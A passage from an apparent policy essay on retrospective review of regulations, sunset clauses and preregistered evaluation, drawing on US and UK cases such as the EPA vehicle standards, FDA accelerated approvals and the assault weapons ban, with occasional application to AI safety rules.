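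The sample was small, and the team mostly read preambles to proposed rules, so it could have missed plans that agencies added later or kept elsewhere. Aldy's larger count of final rules makes it unlikely that these limitations explain the result. In 2011 the White House official in charge of regulatory review had already told agencies to write future rules so that their consequences would be easier to evaluate.

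In December 2014, ACUS adopted much of Aldy's proposal in *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*. It also suggested that agencies consider assigning the review to officials who had neither written nor enforced the rule, and designing some rules to allow different approaches in different places so that a reviewer could compare them. Both counts cover rules from before this advice, so they can't show whether it worked.

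*Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, a study of the presidential orders and major laws on reviewing existing rules, finds that the US federal government has almost always asked the agency that issued a rule to review it, one rule at a time, with a focus on cost and whether the rule was still relevant. Such reviews can improve a particular rule, but they are poorly suited to learning which kinds of rules work.

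In *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), ACUS advised more frequent reviews where technology changes quickly or the original estimates were very uncertain, and less frequent ones where reviews are expensive or people have invested on the assumption that a rule will last. The first two conditions clearly apply to frontier AI. But the EPA and the Federal Communications Commission had already told GAO that reviews every year or two left them too little time to gather data or see any new effects before the next one began.

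### Britain's overdue reviews

British ministers have a firmer duty to review regulations than most US agencies do. Under the 2015 Act on small business, a regulation with a review clause needs a published report, called a post-implementation review, within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that scrutinises the evidence behind British regulation, found that fewer than 40 percent of regulations had one by the required deadline (*Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind*, 2025).

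The environment department, Defra, had an especially poor record. The Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog, found that Defra had missed the deadline for all 49 reviews of environmental laws that were due, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*. Another seven reviews were not yet due.

In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee published a league table of the departments with the worst backlogs of overdue reviews, and got eight of them to promise to clear these (*Post-implementation reviews*, 2025). The number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 to 47 by December. Publicity may well have helped, though nobody can say how many reviews the departments would have finished anyway. In May 2026 the committee reported that the number was still 47 (*Progress stalls on post-implementation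 reviews*, 2026). Departments had made little progress on the old backlog, and new reviews had become overdue.

A British regulation does not lapse if its review deadline is missed, and neither the minister nor the department faces a penalty. Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives*, trace the problem to the low priority that governments give to regulation compared with taxes and spending. Even a completed review may not lead to action. In June 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee was still urging departments to respond to completed reviews with a timetable, a named person or team in charge and a way of tracking progress (*From review to reform*, 2026).

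### A review that reached both answers

Agencies sometimes carry out a thorough review on schedule. In 2012 the EPA set greenhouse gas limits for new cars and light trucks for model years 2017 to 2025. Because the later limits were so far off, the agency wrote a mid-term evaluation into the regulation. It had to determine by 1 April 2018 whether the limits for 2022 to 2025 were still "appropriate", weighing listed factors that included the cost and availability of technology, fuel savings, safety and the effect on the car industry. It also had to publish a draft technical report for comment. The limits would stay unless the agency decided they were not appropriate, in which case it had to begin the formal process of changing them.

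The EPA published the technical report in July 2016 with NHTSA, the car safety regulator, and California's air regulator. In 2012 the EPA had predicted that new vehicles in 2025 would average the equivalent of 54.5 miles per gallon. The report lowered this to between 50 and 53, mainly because petrol was cheaper than expected and people were buying more trucks and large cars, which had looser limits. But it found that carmakers could meet the limits at a similar or lower cost than the agency had predicted. A reviewer who looked only at the 54.5 mpg prediction would have thought the rule was failing, but carmakers were complying and buyers were choosing bigger vehicles.

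Three weeks after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the EPA proposed to keep the limits. It made the decision final in January 2017, about a week before the inauguration and more than a year before the deadline. Carmakers complained that it had rushed. The new administration reopened the evaluation that March, and in April 2018 the EPA determined that the limits were not appropriate, saying that its earlier assumptions were too optimistic and the limits might be too strict.

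A group of states sued. In October 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the new determination only started the process of changing the limits and was not a final decision. The following year the administration finished that process, and the limits were set to tighten by 1.5 percent a year instead of about 5 percent. The EPA made them stricter in 2021 under President Biden. In February 2026, with Trump back in office, the agency repealed all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles.

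The evaluation had a date, a list of factors, a large body of public evidence and a consequence. It was still open to reversal because the head of the EPA, a presidential appointee, made the decision, and because the regulation did not define "appropriate" numerically, for example by setting a compliance cost above which the limits would be too strict. With so many factors to weigh, two administrations could reach opposite conclusions without either clearly breaking the rule. A numerical test and an outside reviewer would have made the reversal harder to justify, but a new government could still have changed the limits through an ordinary rulemaking.

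It was also reasonable for the new administration to ask whether cheaper petrol had weakened the case for the limits. But a review clause also gives an incoming government a convenient opportunity to do what it had already decided to do.

### Drugs approved before the proof arrives

In accelerated drug approval, the company has to produce the later evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created this route in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can win approval by showing that its drug has an effect thought likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might be approved because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real. If the trial fails, or the company does not carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw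 the approval.

Many of these trials ran late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, and that the confirmatory trials for 104 of them were incomplete. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Most of the delays were shorter than five years, but four drugs had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

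These figures look better than the British ones. Only about an eighth of accelerated approvals had an overdue trial at the time of the report, and some trials were late for understandable reasons. Patients may not want to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug. But a company that is already selling a drug also has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales.

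Bad results did not lead to quick withdrawal either. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a confirmatory trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the agency did not make the withdrawal final until April 2023. Doctors could still prescribe Makena for about four years after the trial failed.

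Congress changed the system in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug is approved. By the date of approval, the agency must set the conditions for the trial, which may include how many patients to enrol and when to finish. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and the FDA must publish information from those reports. Failing to pursue a trial diligently is now a violation of the law in itself, so the FDA has penalties available short of withdrawing the drug. Congress also replaced the slow hearing process for withdrawals with a faster one.

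In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally count a trial as under way only if the company had begun enrolling patients. This avoids the recruitment problem, because patients join before they can get the drug elsewhere. It also puts pressure on the company before approval, when it is most eager to cooperate.

A legislature could do something similar with an AI safety rule by requiring companies and agencies to start collecting data before the rule takes effect. Deciding who should face the pressure to finish would be harder. A drug company always gains from delay if its drug might fail the trial. With a safety rule, whether supporters or opponents gain from delay depends on what happens to the rule if the review isn't finished on time.

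## What happens when a law expires unless it is renewed?

Under a sunset clause, delay usually helps the law's opponents. In 1789, the first US Congress put an expiry date on its import tax. During the debate, some members thought the date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. According to Gersen, Elbridge Gerry, a representative from Massachusetts, replied that without a date, the president or a single house could block the repeal.

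An expiry date lets a minority of senators end a law by blocking its renewal. Suppose 55 US senators support a safety law and 45 oppose it. Most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate. If the law is permanent, the 45 don't have enough votes to repeal it. If it expires, they can end it by refusing to let a renewal come to a vote. The date therefore matters most for laws with middling support. Congress would probably keep a law that nearly everyone likes and end one that nearly everyone dislikes, with or without an expiry date.

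### The case for a temporary law

Gersen divides the political effort a law requires into passing it and then defending or attacking it. An expiry date shifts some of the effort of passing the law onto a later legislature. It also reduces the effort spent fighting over the law for a while, since opponents of a three-year law have little reason to seek repeal in year two. Gersen finds no general reason to think that temporary laws take more or less effort overall than permanent ones, so the case for temporary laws rests mainly on information.

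By the renewal date, legislators should know at least as much as they did at the first vote, and public fear may have subsided. People tend to overestimate a vivid new danger, and a temporary law lets legislators respond at once without committing themselves for decades. Companies often know more about the danger than legislators, and they have more reason to be honest if they will need to persuade the legislature again at renewal. If a lobbyist exaggerates the cost of a rule, legislators can hold it against them at the next vote. Gersen compares temporary laws to venture capital, where investors fund a start-up in stages and can stop if it disappoints them. Investors usually set milestones for each stage, which Gersen thinks would be harder for legislators. Written predictions would be an attempt to set such milestones.

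If the first decision was probably right, legislators learn little from a second vote, and opponents get another chance to end a good law. A temporary law can also be a misleading test of a permanent one, because companies may respond to the two differently. A developer that expects a security rule to lapse in three years might hire guards instead of rebuilding its data centre, and a reviewer would then measure the effect of a weaker rule than Congress intended.

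Legislators can also ignore what they learn. Congress had extensive evidence that a tax credit for hiring certain workers did little or nothing to increase hiring, but extended it anyway. It did let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes that Congress neither renews temporary laws automatically nor reliably uses the new information.

### The assault weapons ban

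In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns with military-style features, and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House had passed an earlier version by only two votes. The final law was to expire after ten years. It ordered the attorney general to study its "impact, if any, on violent and drug trafficking crime" (quoted in Underhill and Ayres) and to report within 30 months.

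The law therefore had an expiry date and a reviewer, and it would lapse by default unless renewed. But it did not predict its effect on crime, so nobody had said how large a fall would justify renewal. It also did not link the study to the expiry date, which came more than seven years after the report was due.

The ban would have been hard to evaluate in any case. Owners could keep and resell the guns and magazines they already had, including about 1.5 million assault weapons. Manufacturers had raised production before the law passed, and afterwards sold legal versions without some of the listed features.

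Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, delivered the study in March 1997. They found effects on the gun market. Prices of the banned guns had risen sharply before the ban and then fallen back, and in 1995 police asked federal agents to trace about a fifth fewer assault weapons. The effect on deaths was much less clear. Roth and Koper's best estimate was that gun murders in 1995 were 6.7 percent lower than expected from existing trends, but with only one year of data they could not rule out chance.

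More years of data might not have settled the question. Before the ban, criminals used assault weapons in about 2 percent of gun crimes by most estimates, and in no more than 8 percent. Suppose the true figure was 5 percent, the ban kept these guns from half of those criminals, and half of that group used another gun instead. Gun crime would then have fallen by 1.25 percent. Gun murders can change by several times that amount from year to year, and in the late 1990s they were falling quickly for other reasons. The limit on magazines could have had a larger effect, because criminals used large magazines more often, but tens of millions of those magazines were still in circulation.

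Koper updated the research in 2004, a few months before the ban was due to expire. The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by 17 to 72 percent in six cities. Criminals had offset this, at least until the late 1990s, by using other guns with large magazines. Koper thought it was too early to judge the ban definitively, and expected the effects of a renewed ban on gun violence to be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". Opponents could take this as evidence that the ban had failed, and supporters could reply that it hadn't had enough time to work.

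In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal but did little to get one passed, and House leaders never held a vote. The ban expired that September.

In 1996 the House had voted 239 to 173 to repeal the same ban, but the Senate did not take up the bill. A majority in one house was therefore not enough to end the ban in 1996 or to save it in 2004. Little of this had to do with evidence about crime, since the 1996 vote came a year before the study and the 2004 vote came a few months before Koper's update. In 2022 the House passed a new ban by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate did not vote on it.

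A conditional sunset would not have solved the problem, because the evidence was so weak that the burden of proof written into the law would have decided the outcome before anyone had collected any data. The inconclusive results would have ended the ban if keeping it required a study finding that it reduced crime, but would have saved it if ending it required a study finding that it did not.

### Lobbying at each renewal

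Each renewal date gives interest groups a reason to lobby again. Underhill and Ayres cite Kysar's argument that legislators can extract concessions from groups that fear losing a favourable law. Gersen expects repeated meetings with legislators to keep lobbyists honest, but those meetings could also lead lobbyists to continue making campaign donations.

Gersen's model shows how legislators might profit from temporary laws. Suppose a law is worth $1 million a year to an industry, starting now, and the industry values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's. A permanent law is worth $1 million/(1 − 0.9), or $10 million, to the industry today. A five-year version is worth about $4.1 million if the industry ignores the chance of renewal. The industry should therefore offer less for the temporary law, but legislators can ask for more in five years. Whether they collect more in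 total depends on how likely each side thinks renewal is.

In *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, a study for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) examined nine countries and the European Union and found that expiry dates had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. They argue that an expiry date, which is meant to make a rule's supporters justify it, in practice alerts the ministries, specialist agencies and interest groups that originally wanted the rule. These supporters have expertise and a shared interest in keeping the rule, while officials responsible for cutting regulation have few natural allies.

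The study measured success as a lighter burden, so a good rule renewed on its merits would count as a failure. For an AI safety rule, the lobbying might also be for expiry rather than renewal, because the companies bearing the cost would be few, rich and well informed, and the people it protected might not know that it was about to expire.

Frequent renewals can also make long-term investment risky. Underhill and Ayres give tax credits for renewable energy as an example. When the US credit for wind power lapsed in 1999, 2001 and 2003, developers installed between 73 and 93 percent less new capacity the following year, even though Congress restored the credit each time. A company that has to build secure facilities to comply with a safety rule would face similar uncertainty.

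### Do legislatures review a law before renewing it?

Scholars often recommend temporary laws as a way to experiment, gather evidence and then legislate better. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) tested this theory against the practice of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. The findings challenge the link between temporary laws and better legislation, according to Bar-Siman-Tov's summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. Temporary laws had grown from 3.49 percent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, so legislators' unfamiliarity with them can't explain the disappointing results.

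Most of the temporary laws in the study expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures renew nearly everything. But a law can expire because the problem has passed or because nobody got round to renewing it, so a high expiry rate doesn't show whether legislators checked what the laws had achieved.

Emergency powers seem more likely to be renewed. The Patriot Act, which expanded US surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, had 16 sections due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended them and then renewed most of them. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, report that Congress renewed the Act several times after very limited evaluation. Governments rarely give up such powers voluntarily, and legislators may fear blame if an attack follows a repeal.

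British renewal debates have often been perfunctory too. When the House of Lords considered in 2003 whether to renew a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, four lords spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. Only 13 members of parliament attended the first debate on renewing the control orders that replaced this power. A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes deciding on a five-year extension of another set of restrictions on suspects.

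The Coronavirus Act 2020 had more safeguards on paper. It was to expire after two years, the Commons had to vote every six months on whether its temporary provisions should continue, and the government had to report every two months. MPs had 90 minutes for the first six-monthly debate. Britain's equality and human rights watchdog complained that the reports gave minimal detail and left out how the powers had affected different groups.

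Molloy and colleagues blame the reviews more than the expiry dates. They would require clearer drafting and a proper review before any renewal. Their examples come mainly from terrorism and the pandemic, where governments were under unusual pressure, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary laws get a careful review. But the examples do point to a risk that would apply to AI laws passed in a hurry. Legislators may debate a bill less carefully because they expect to revisit it, and then renew it without much debate because it is already in force.

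From 1976, many American states passed general sunset laws, under which whole agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. The review in Texas takes far more work than a 90-minute debate. Each agency first evaluates itself. The paid staff of a permanent commission then analyse its performance and costs and whether it is needed, and the commission holds public hearings, as the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes.

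Even so, in several states covered by the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, most of the agencies and laws under review continued, though legislatures modified many of them. The underlying study treats the process largely as a bargaining tool. Part-time legislatures know less than the governor's officials, but a credible threat of closure can get them useful changes to an agency without closing it. However, a 1990 survey that Molloy and colleagues cite found that 12 states had discontinued their sunset reviews because of the money and time involved, intensive lobbying, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies had closed.

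### Did sunset laws make American states richer?

Earlier studies found no difference in spending between states with more sunset provisions and states with fewer. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones 2026, *Journal of Regulatory Economics*), a newer study, uses about 60 years of state data and estimates that sunset provisions raised output per person by $14,000 in 2022 dollars, or 59.8 percent. Its main method, difference-in-differences, compares how output changed in states that adopted sunset laws with how it changed in states that had not.

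Other summaries of the same research give a smaller figure. In one published by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, Quandt puts the gain at about 27 percent, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the estimates range from 27 to 60 percent. Cicero, which campaigns for changes in state policy, employs Quandt as its chief economist.

Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A 27 percent gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year over the long run, so reviewing agencies would have had to more than double a typical state's growth rate.

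The method works only if adopting states would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the comparison states, after adjustment for measured differences, and that could easily be false. Colorado, Texas, Louisiana and Alaska all adopted sunset laws in the mid-1970s, just as high oil prices were enriching oil-producing states. This may not explain the whole result, but it is a reason to doubt the estimate. Quandt's summary also reports that the effect is meaningfully smaller when poorly matched states are excluded, that some groups of states show negative effects, and that the gains taper off about five years after adoption.

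Quandt and Jones also used a synthetic control, which compares the state under study with a combination of data from several other states. With this method, they found a robust gain only in Tennessee, of about $3,000 per person. Tennessee's administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Results for New Hampshire and Utah, which also put expiry dates on rules, were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's policy was too recent to judge.

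Tennessee may have benefited, but a clear result in only one of four states is weak evidence that sunset laws help in general. Quandt suggests that if they do help, most of the gain comes from the first round of reviews, when legislatures clear out a backlog of useless agencies and rules. New AI laws would have no such backlog.

### Winning over opponents

Legislators often add an expiry date to get a controversial bill passed. Underhill and Ayres describe a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31 percent had some time limit, and 13 percent of those became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent bills. Using a model that assumes sunset clauses make bills easier to pass, Fagan and Bilgel estimate that a clause raises the chance of passage by about 60 percent. But the bills also differed in other ways, and sponsors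 may be more likely to add expiry dates to bills that already have a good chance of passing.

Underhill and Ayres's experiment avoided this problem by randomly varying the clause. Each participant read about one liberal, conservative or neutral law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Both kinds of sunset clause set a five-year limit, but under the conditional kind the law would continue if the health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7. The average ratings among political opponents were:

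| Participants and law | No expiry | Plain sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals rating a conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives rating a liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

The clauses reduced liberals' opposition to conservative laws but didn't turn most opponents into supporters. Average support rose by about 0.6 points but stayed below the midpoint of 4. The conditional clause didn't raise support significantly more than the plain one, so promising an official test added few, if any, supporters.

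Each average in the table is based on 58 to 106 people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Underhill and Ayres designed the study to detect effects in the whole sample, not in these smaller groups, and did not predict the difference between liberals and conservatives. Legislators might also react differently, since they know how often Congress renews expiring laws. The result is only weak evidence that sunset clauses favour one party.

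A trial period can itself increase support for a law. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in Israel on whether people would let the security service use physical force when interrogating terrorism suspects. In the first, 1,206 people read about a policy that was either new or had already been in force for up to five years. Those who rejected it could then consider a shorter version.

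Across the experiments, people were more willing to approve a temporary policy when it was offered as a compromise. They were also more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one, although those in the first experiment had no information about whether the existing policy had worked. These results suggest that a law has an advantage at renewal just from being in force, which makes renewal less of a fresh test than it is in theory. That advantage might help a useful safety rule as much as a bad one.

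Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit argue in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* that legislators should not use expiry dates merely to overcome opposition. If legislators include an expiry date only as a concession, they may have no plan to learn anything about the law before it expires.

### A lapse that nobody planned

A widely supported law can still expire by accident. In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical details of cyberattacks with each other or the government. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Many members of both parties, the Trump administration and much of the industry wanted to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, opposed a simple extension. The House had put a short-term renewal into a spending bill, but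 the Senate failed to pass that bill in time, and the Act expired.

The law lapsed as the federal government shut down. For about six weeks, companies had to consider whether sharing new information exposed them to legal risk. The bill that reopened the government on 12 November also revived the law until 30 January 2026. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

The lapse had little to do with how well the law worked. Short extensions kept the law in force, but each one set a new deadline that could get caught up in an unrelated budget dispute. Such gaps would be especially harmful for a safety rule that companies must follow continuously. A company might stop reporting incidents or pause a security programme during a lapse, and nobody could recover the missing information afterwards.

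### Expiry as a penalty for a missed review

In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services tried to use expiry to enforce section 610, the duty to review rules that affect small organisations. Under its new rule, most of the department's regulations would expire ten years after they were issued unless officials had assessed them and, where section 610 applied, reviewed them. For regulations that were already old, officials would have five years.

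An agency that could lose its regulations has a much stronger reason to finish its reviews on time than the British departments had, because their regulations stayed in force even when reviews were overdue.

The threat of expiry only works, however, if the agency wants to keep the regulation. Officials who dislike it could leave the review unfinished and get a repeal without having to explain it. Normally, an agency that wants to repeal a regulation must propose the change, consider public comments and give reasons that can survive a challenge in court. Expiry would also mostly harm people outside the agency. If a food safety rule expired because the department was short of staff, consumers would lose protection, and companies would be unsure which standards applied.

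The rule never took effect. Santa Clara County in California and several health and environmental groups sued in March 2021. The department, by then under President Biden, postponed the rule and withdrew it in May 2022, partly because it would have taken resources from other work and because unintended expirations could cause harm.

President Trump went further in April 2025 with an executive order telling several energy and environmental agencies to add expiry dates to many existing regulations, generally one year after the amendment adding the date took effect. New regulations would initially last up to five years. Before a regulation expired, the agency had to ask the public about its costs and benefits, and could then extend it for up to five years at a time. That October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, moved to add such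 dates to regulations it considered outdated or unnecessary.

Under the 2021 health rule, a regulation would have survived if officials completed the review and did not decide to change or rescind it, whereas the 2025 order ends a regulation unless the agency extends it. The order came from an administration that wanted fewer energy regulations, so the people choosing whether to extend them had been told to prefer repeal. The order provides for public comment but sets no level of cost or benefit at which a regulation must stay.

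*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes a more limited use of expiry, tied to periodic reviews of the costs and benefits of economically significant regulations. Manns would give the reviews to agencies' inspectors general, internal watchdogs who do not write the rules. This would take the assessment away from officials with a stake in the original forecast, though a president can still replace an inspector general. Manns would test the reviews in a pilot study before extending them across the executive branch.

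## What has registering predictions in advance changed in research and policy evaluation?

Even a reviewer with no stake in a rule can reach the wrong verdict by checking many results and reporting the most striking one. Suppose a rule has no effect, and its reviewer looks at twenty outcomes, such as incidents, complaints and spending on security. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 percent of the time. Each outcome therefore has about a 5 percent chance of showing a false effect. If the outcomes are independent, the reviewer has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one.

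Half of these false effects would look like benefits and half like harms. A supporter looking only for benefits would find at least one about 40 percent of the time, and so would an opponent looking only for harms. Real outcomes tend to move together, which lowers these figures, but a reviewer can also choose the period, the subgroup and the comparison group, which raises them. If the reviewer named one outcome and one method beforehand, the risk of a false effect would be 5 percent.

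Researchers call this kind of selective reporting "p-hacking" or "fishing", and it doesn't require dishonesty. Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, describe researchers who see a result they like and sincerely conclude that the analysis that produced it was the right one all along. Preregistration is meant to prevent this, and there is now some evidence on how well it works.

### Heart disease trials before and after registration

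*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers preregistered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 but all 25 of the later ones. They used ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that requires them to name a primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment.

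Of the 30 trials before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) from 2000 on. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in nearly half of the newer trials.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for why fewer of the newer trials found a benefit. The share of trials using placebos had barely changed, which counts against the idea that newer trials more often compared drugs with effective treatments. A shift to outcomes that are harder to improve also seems unlikely to explain the drop. About half of the older trials measured something like blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the newer ones. But among the trials on their list that counted deaths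 or events such as strokes, about seven of 14 older ones found a benefit, compared with one of 21 newer ones.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change. Registration probably explains part of it, because many of the newer trials had a favourable result that their researchers could not present as the main one.

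Researchers can still change a registered outcome, but the registry keeps a record of the change, as Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2014) explain in *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. A follow-up study, *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, notes that researchers change the primary outcome in a substantial proportion of trials after the listed start date, and links these changes to whether a trial reports a significant result. A legislature might also have good reasons to amend a prediction in a law, but readers would need to see the original version and the date of the change.

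### Registration with and without a detailed plan

In economics, a researcher can register a study with only a general description of it. A pre-analysis plan also specifies the hypotheses the researcher will test, the data they will use and the calculations they will run.

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examined 15,992 results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. One sign of selective reporting is that too many results only just reach statistical significance and too few only just miss it. Registration alone made no clear difference to this pattern. Among registered trials, however, the pattern was weaker in those with a full pre-analysis plan, whose results near the 5 percent threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to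 be significant.

Careful researchers may be more likely to write a plan, so the plans themselves may explain less of the 10-point difference than they appear to. That difference also comes from fewer than 1,200 results near the threshold. Still, a vague registration would plausibly have little effect, because it leaves the researcher with nearly as many choices as before. A vague prediction in a law would have the same weakness.

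According to Brodeur and colleagues, randomised trials in economics also have less selective reporting than other methods, so plans might achieve more in non-randomised studies. Most reviews of laws would be non-randomised, since legislatures rarely assign laws at random.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

Ofosu and Posner read 195 plans that researchers had registered between 2011 and 2016, mostly for experiments in economics and political science. They could also compare 93 of the plans with the resulting papers.

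The study used a test from the economist Benjamin Olken to decide whether a plan defined its main measures clearly. A measure is clear if two programmers, working separately from the plan, would prepare the same data without asking any questions. By this standard, 77 percent of the main outcomes were clear. Researchers were much worse at planning for problems. Only a quarter of the plans covered missing data or people dropping out of the study, and only 8 percent covered extreme values.

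Some plans were so broad that they hardly restricted the researcher. About 8 percent listed more than 50 hypotheses, which repeats the problem of the twenty outcomes on a larger scale. A statistical correction can adjust for the number of tests, but only 29 percent of the plans with more than five hypotheses included one.

Many papers then departed from the plan:

- In 61 percent of cases, the paper reported the results for every main hypothesis. The rest left out at least one.
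- In 18 percent, the paper tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and most of these papers did not mention this.
- In 14 papers, the researchers used a different statistical model from the one they had planned. Only one paper disclosed the change.

Journal space and requests from editors probably account for many of the omissions. But few people check papers against their plans. In a 2018 survey of researchers by Ofosu and Posner, only 39 percent of those who had submitted preregistered work to a journal said a reviewer had ever mentioned their plan. A law could do better by assigning someone to compare the results with the plan.

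In the same survey, 88 percent of researchers said they usually spent a week or more writing a plan, and about a third said that doing so had delayed a project. Even so, 64 percent thought it was worth the time, and eight in ten said that writing a plan had led them to improve the study. Legislators might get a similar benefit from having to decide how they would measure a law's success, even if the later review never took place.

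### The minimum wage studies

The closest precedent for preregistering the evaluation of a law is a series of studies on the US minimum wage. Economists have argued for decades about whether raising it causes low-paid workers to lose their jobs. In the 1990s David Levine, then editor of the journal *Industrial Relations*, was concerned about "author effects", where one team consistently finds larger or smaller effects than another. The journal invited researchers to commit to their methods before the data came out, and agreed to decide whether to publish based on the research design, regardless of the findings. David Neumark, an economist whose work often finds job losses, was the only one to take part.

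The federal minimum wage rose in October 1996 and again in September 1997. Neumark submitted a research design before the government released the first relevant employment data in May 1997. The study, published in 2001, found some job losses among people aged 16 to 24 and among less educated workers, but not among teenagers as a separate group. Some of the results were fragile, perhaps because the study used only data from after the submission, and there was little of it.

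Neumark tried again two decades later with Maysen Yen, this time studying minimum wages set by cities. Neumark and Yen (2021), in *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*, describe a plan that they registered on 24 September 2019, two days before the first release of survey data for 2018. They fixed the following in advance:

- **Data.** They would use the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, and run the analysis once with the 2018 data and again when the 2019 data came out.
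- **Outcomes.** They would measure employment among teenagers, people aged 16 to 24 and adults who had not finished high school, and the shares of people below 50, 100 and 150 percent of the poverty line.
- **Timing.** They would compare each year's outcomes with the previous year's minimum wage.
- **Method.** They would compare each Californian city that had its own minimum wage with a weighted combination of other places, then analyse the Californian cities together, and finally look at cities nationwide.

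They even registered their computer code. When they later found errors in it, they changed the code to match the plan. The plan may also have made the study more credible given its funder, the Employment Policies Institute, a think tank critical of minimum wage increases. The institute could comment on a draft but had no control over the final paper, and the main methods were already registered.

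The results were weak. The estimates for individual cities were too imprecise to show whether employment had risen or fallen. Across California, most estimates pointed to job losses, but none was statistically significant. Nationally, a 10 percent rise in a city's minimum wage was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percent in teenage employment. This was significant only at the looser 10 percent level, and there was no similar evidence for the other two groups. Neumark and Yen acknowledge that their study would have had trouble detecting a true effect two-thirds as large, which is within the range other studies have found.

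The plan also limited how far Neumark and Yen could follow up an unclear result. In some of the analyses, poverty seemed to fall where cities had raised the minimum wage. But in California, poverty had already been falling faster in those cities before the increases, so the wage laws may not have been responsible. The obvious next step was to adjust all the analyses for the earlier trend. Neumark and Yen left most of this to other researchers, because choosing new analyses after seeing the results would have brought back the problem the plan was meant to solve.

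Clemens and Strain (2024) took a more flexible approach in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes*. They first analysed state minimum wage increases using data up to 2015. In January 2017 they committed to repeating the analysis as new data arrived, up to 2019, and to comparing large increases with small ones. They found that large increases reduced employment among people with little experience and education by just over 2.5 percentage points, while small increases had, on average, no detectable effect.

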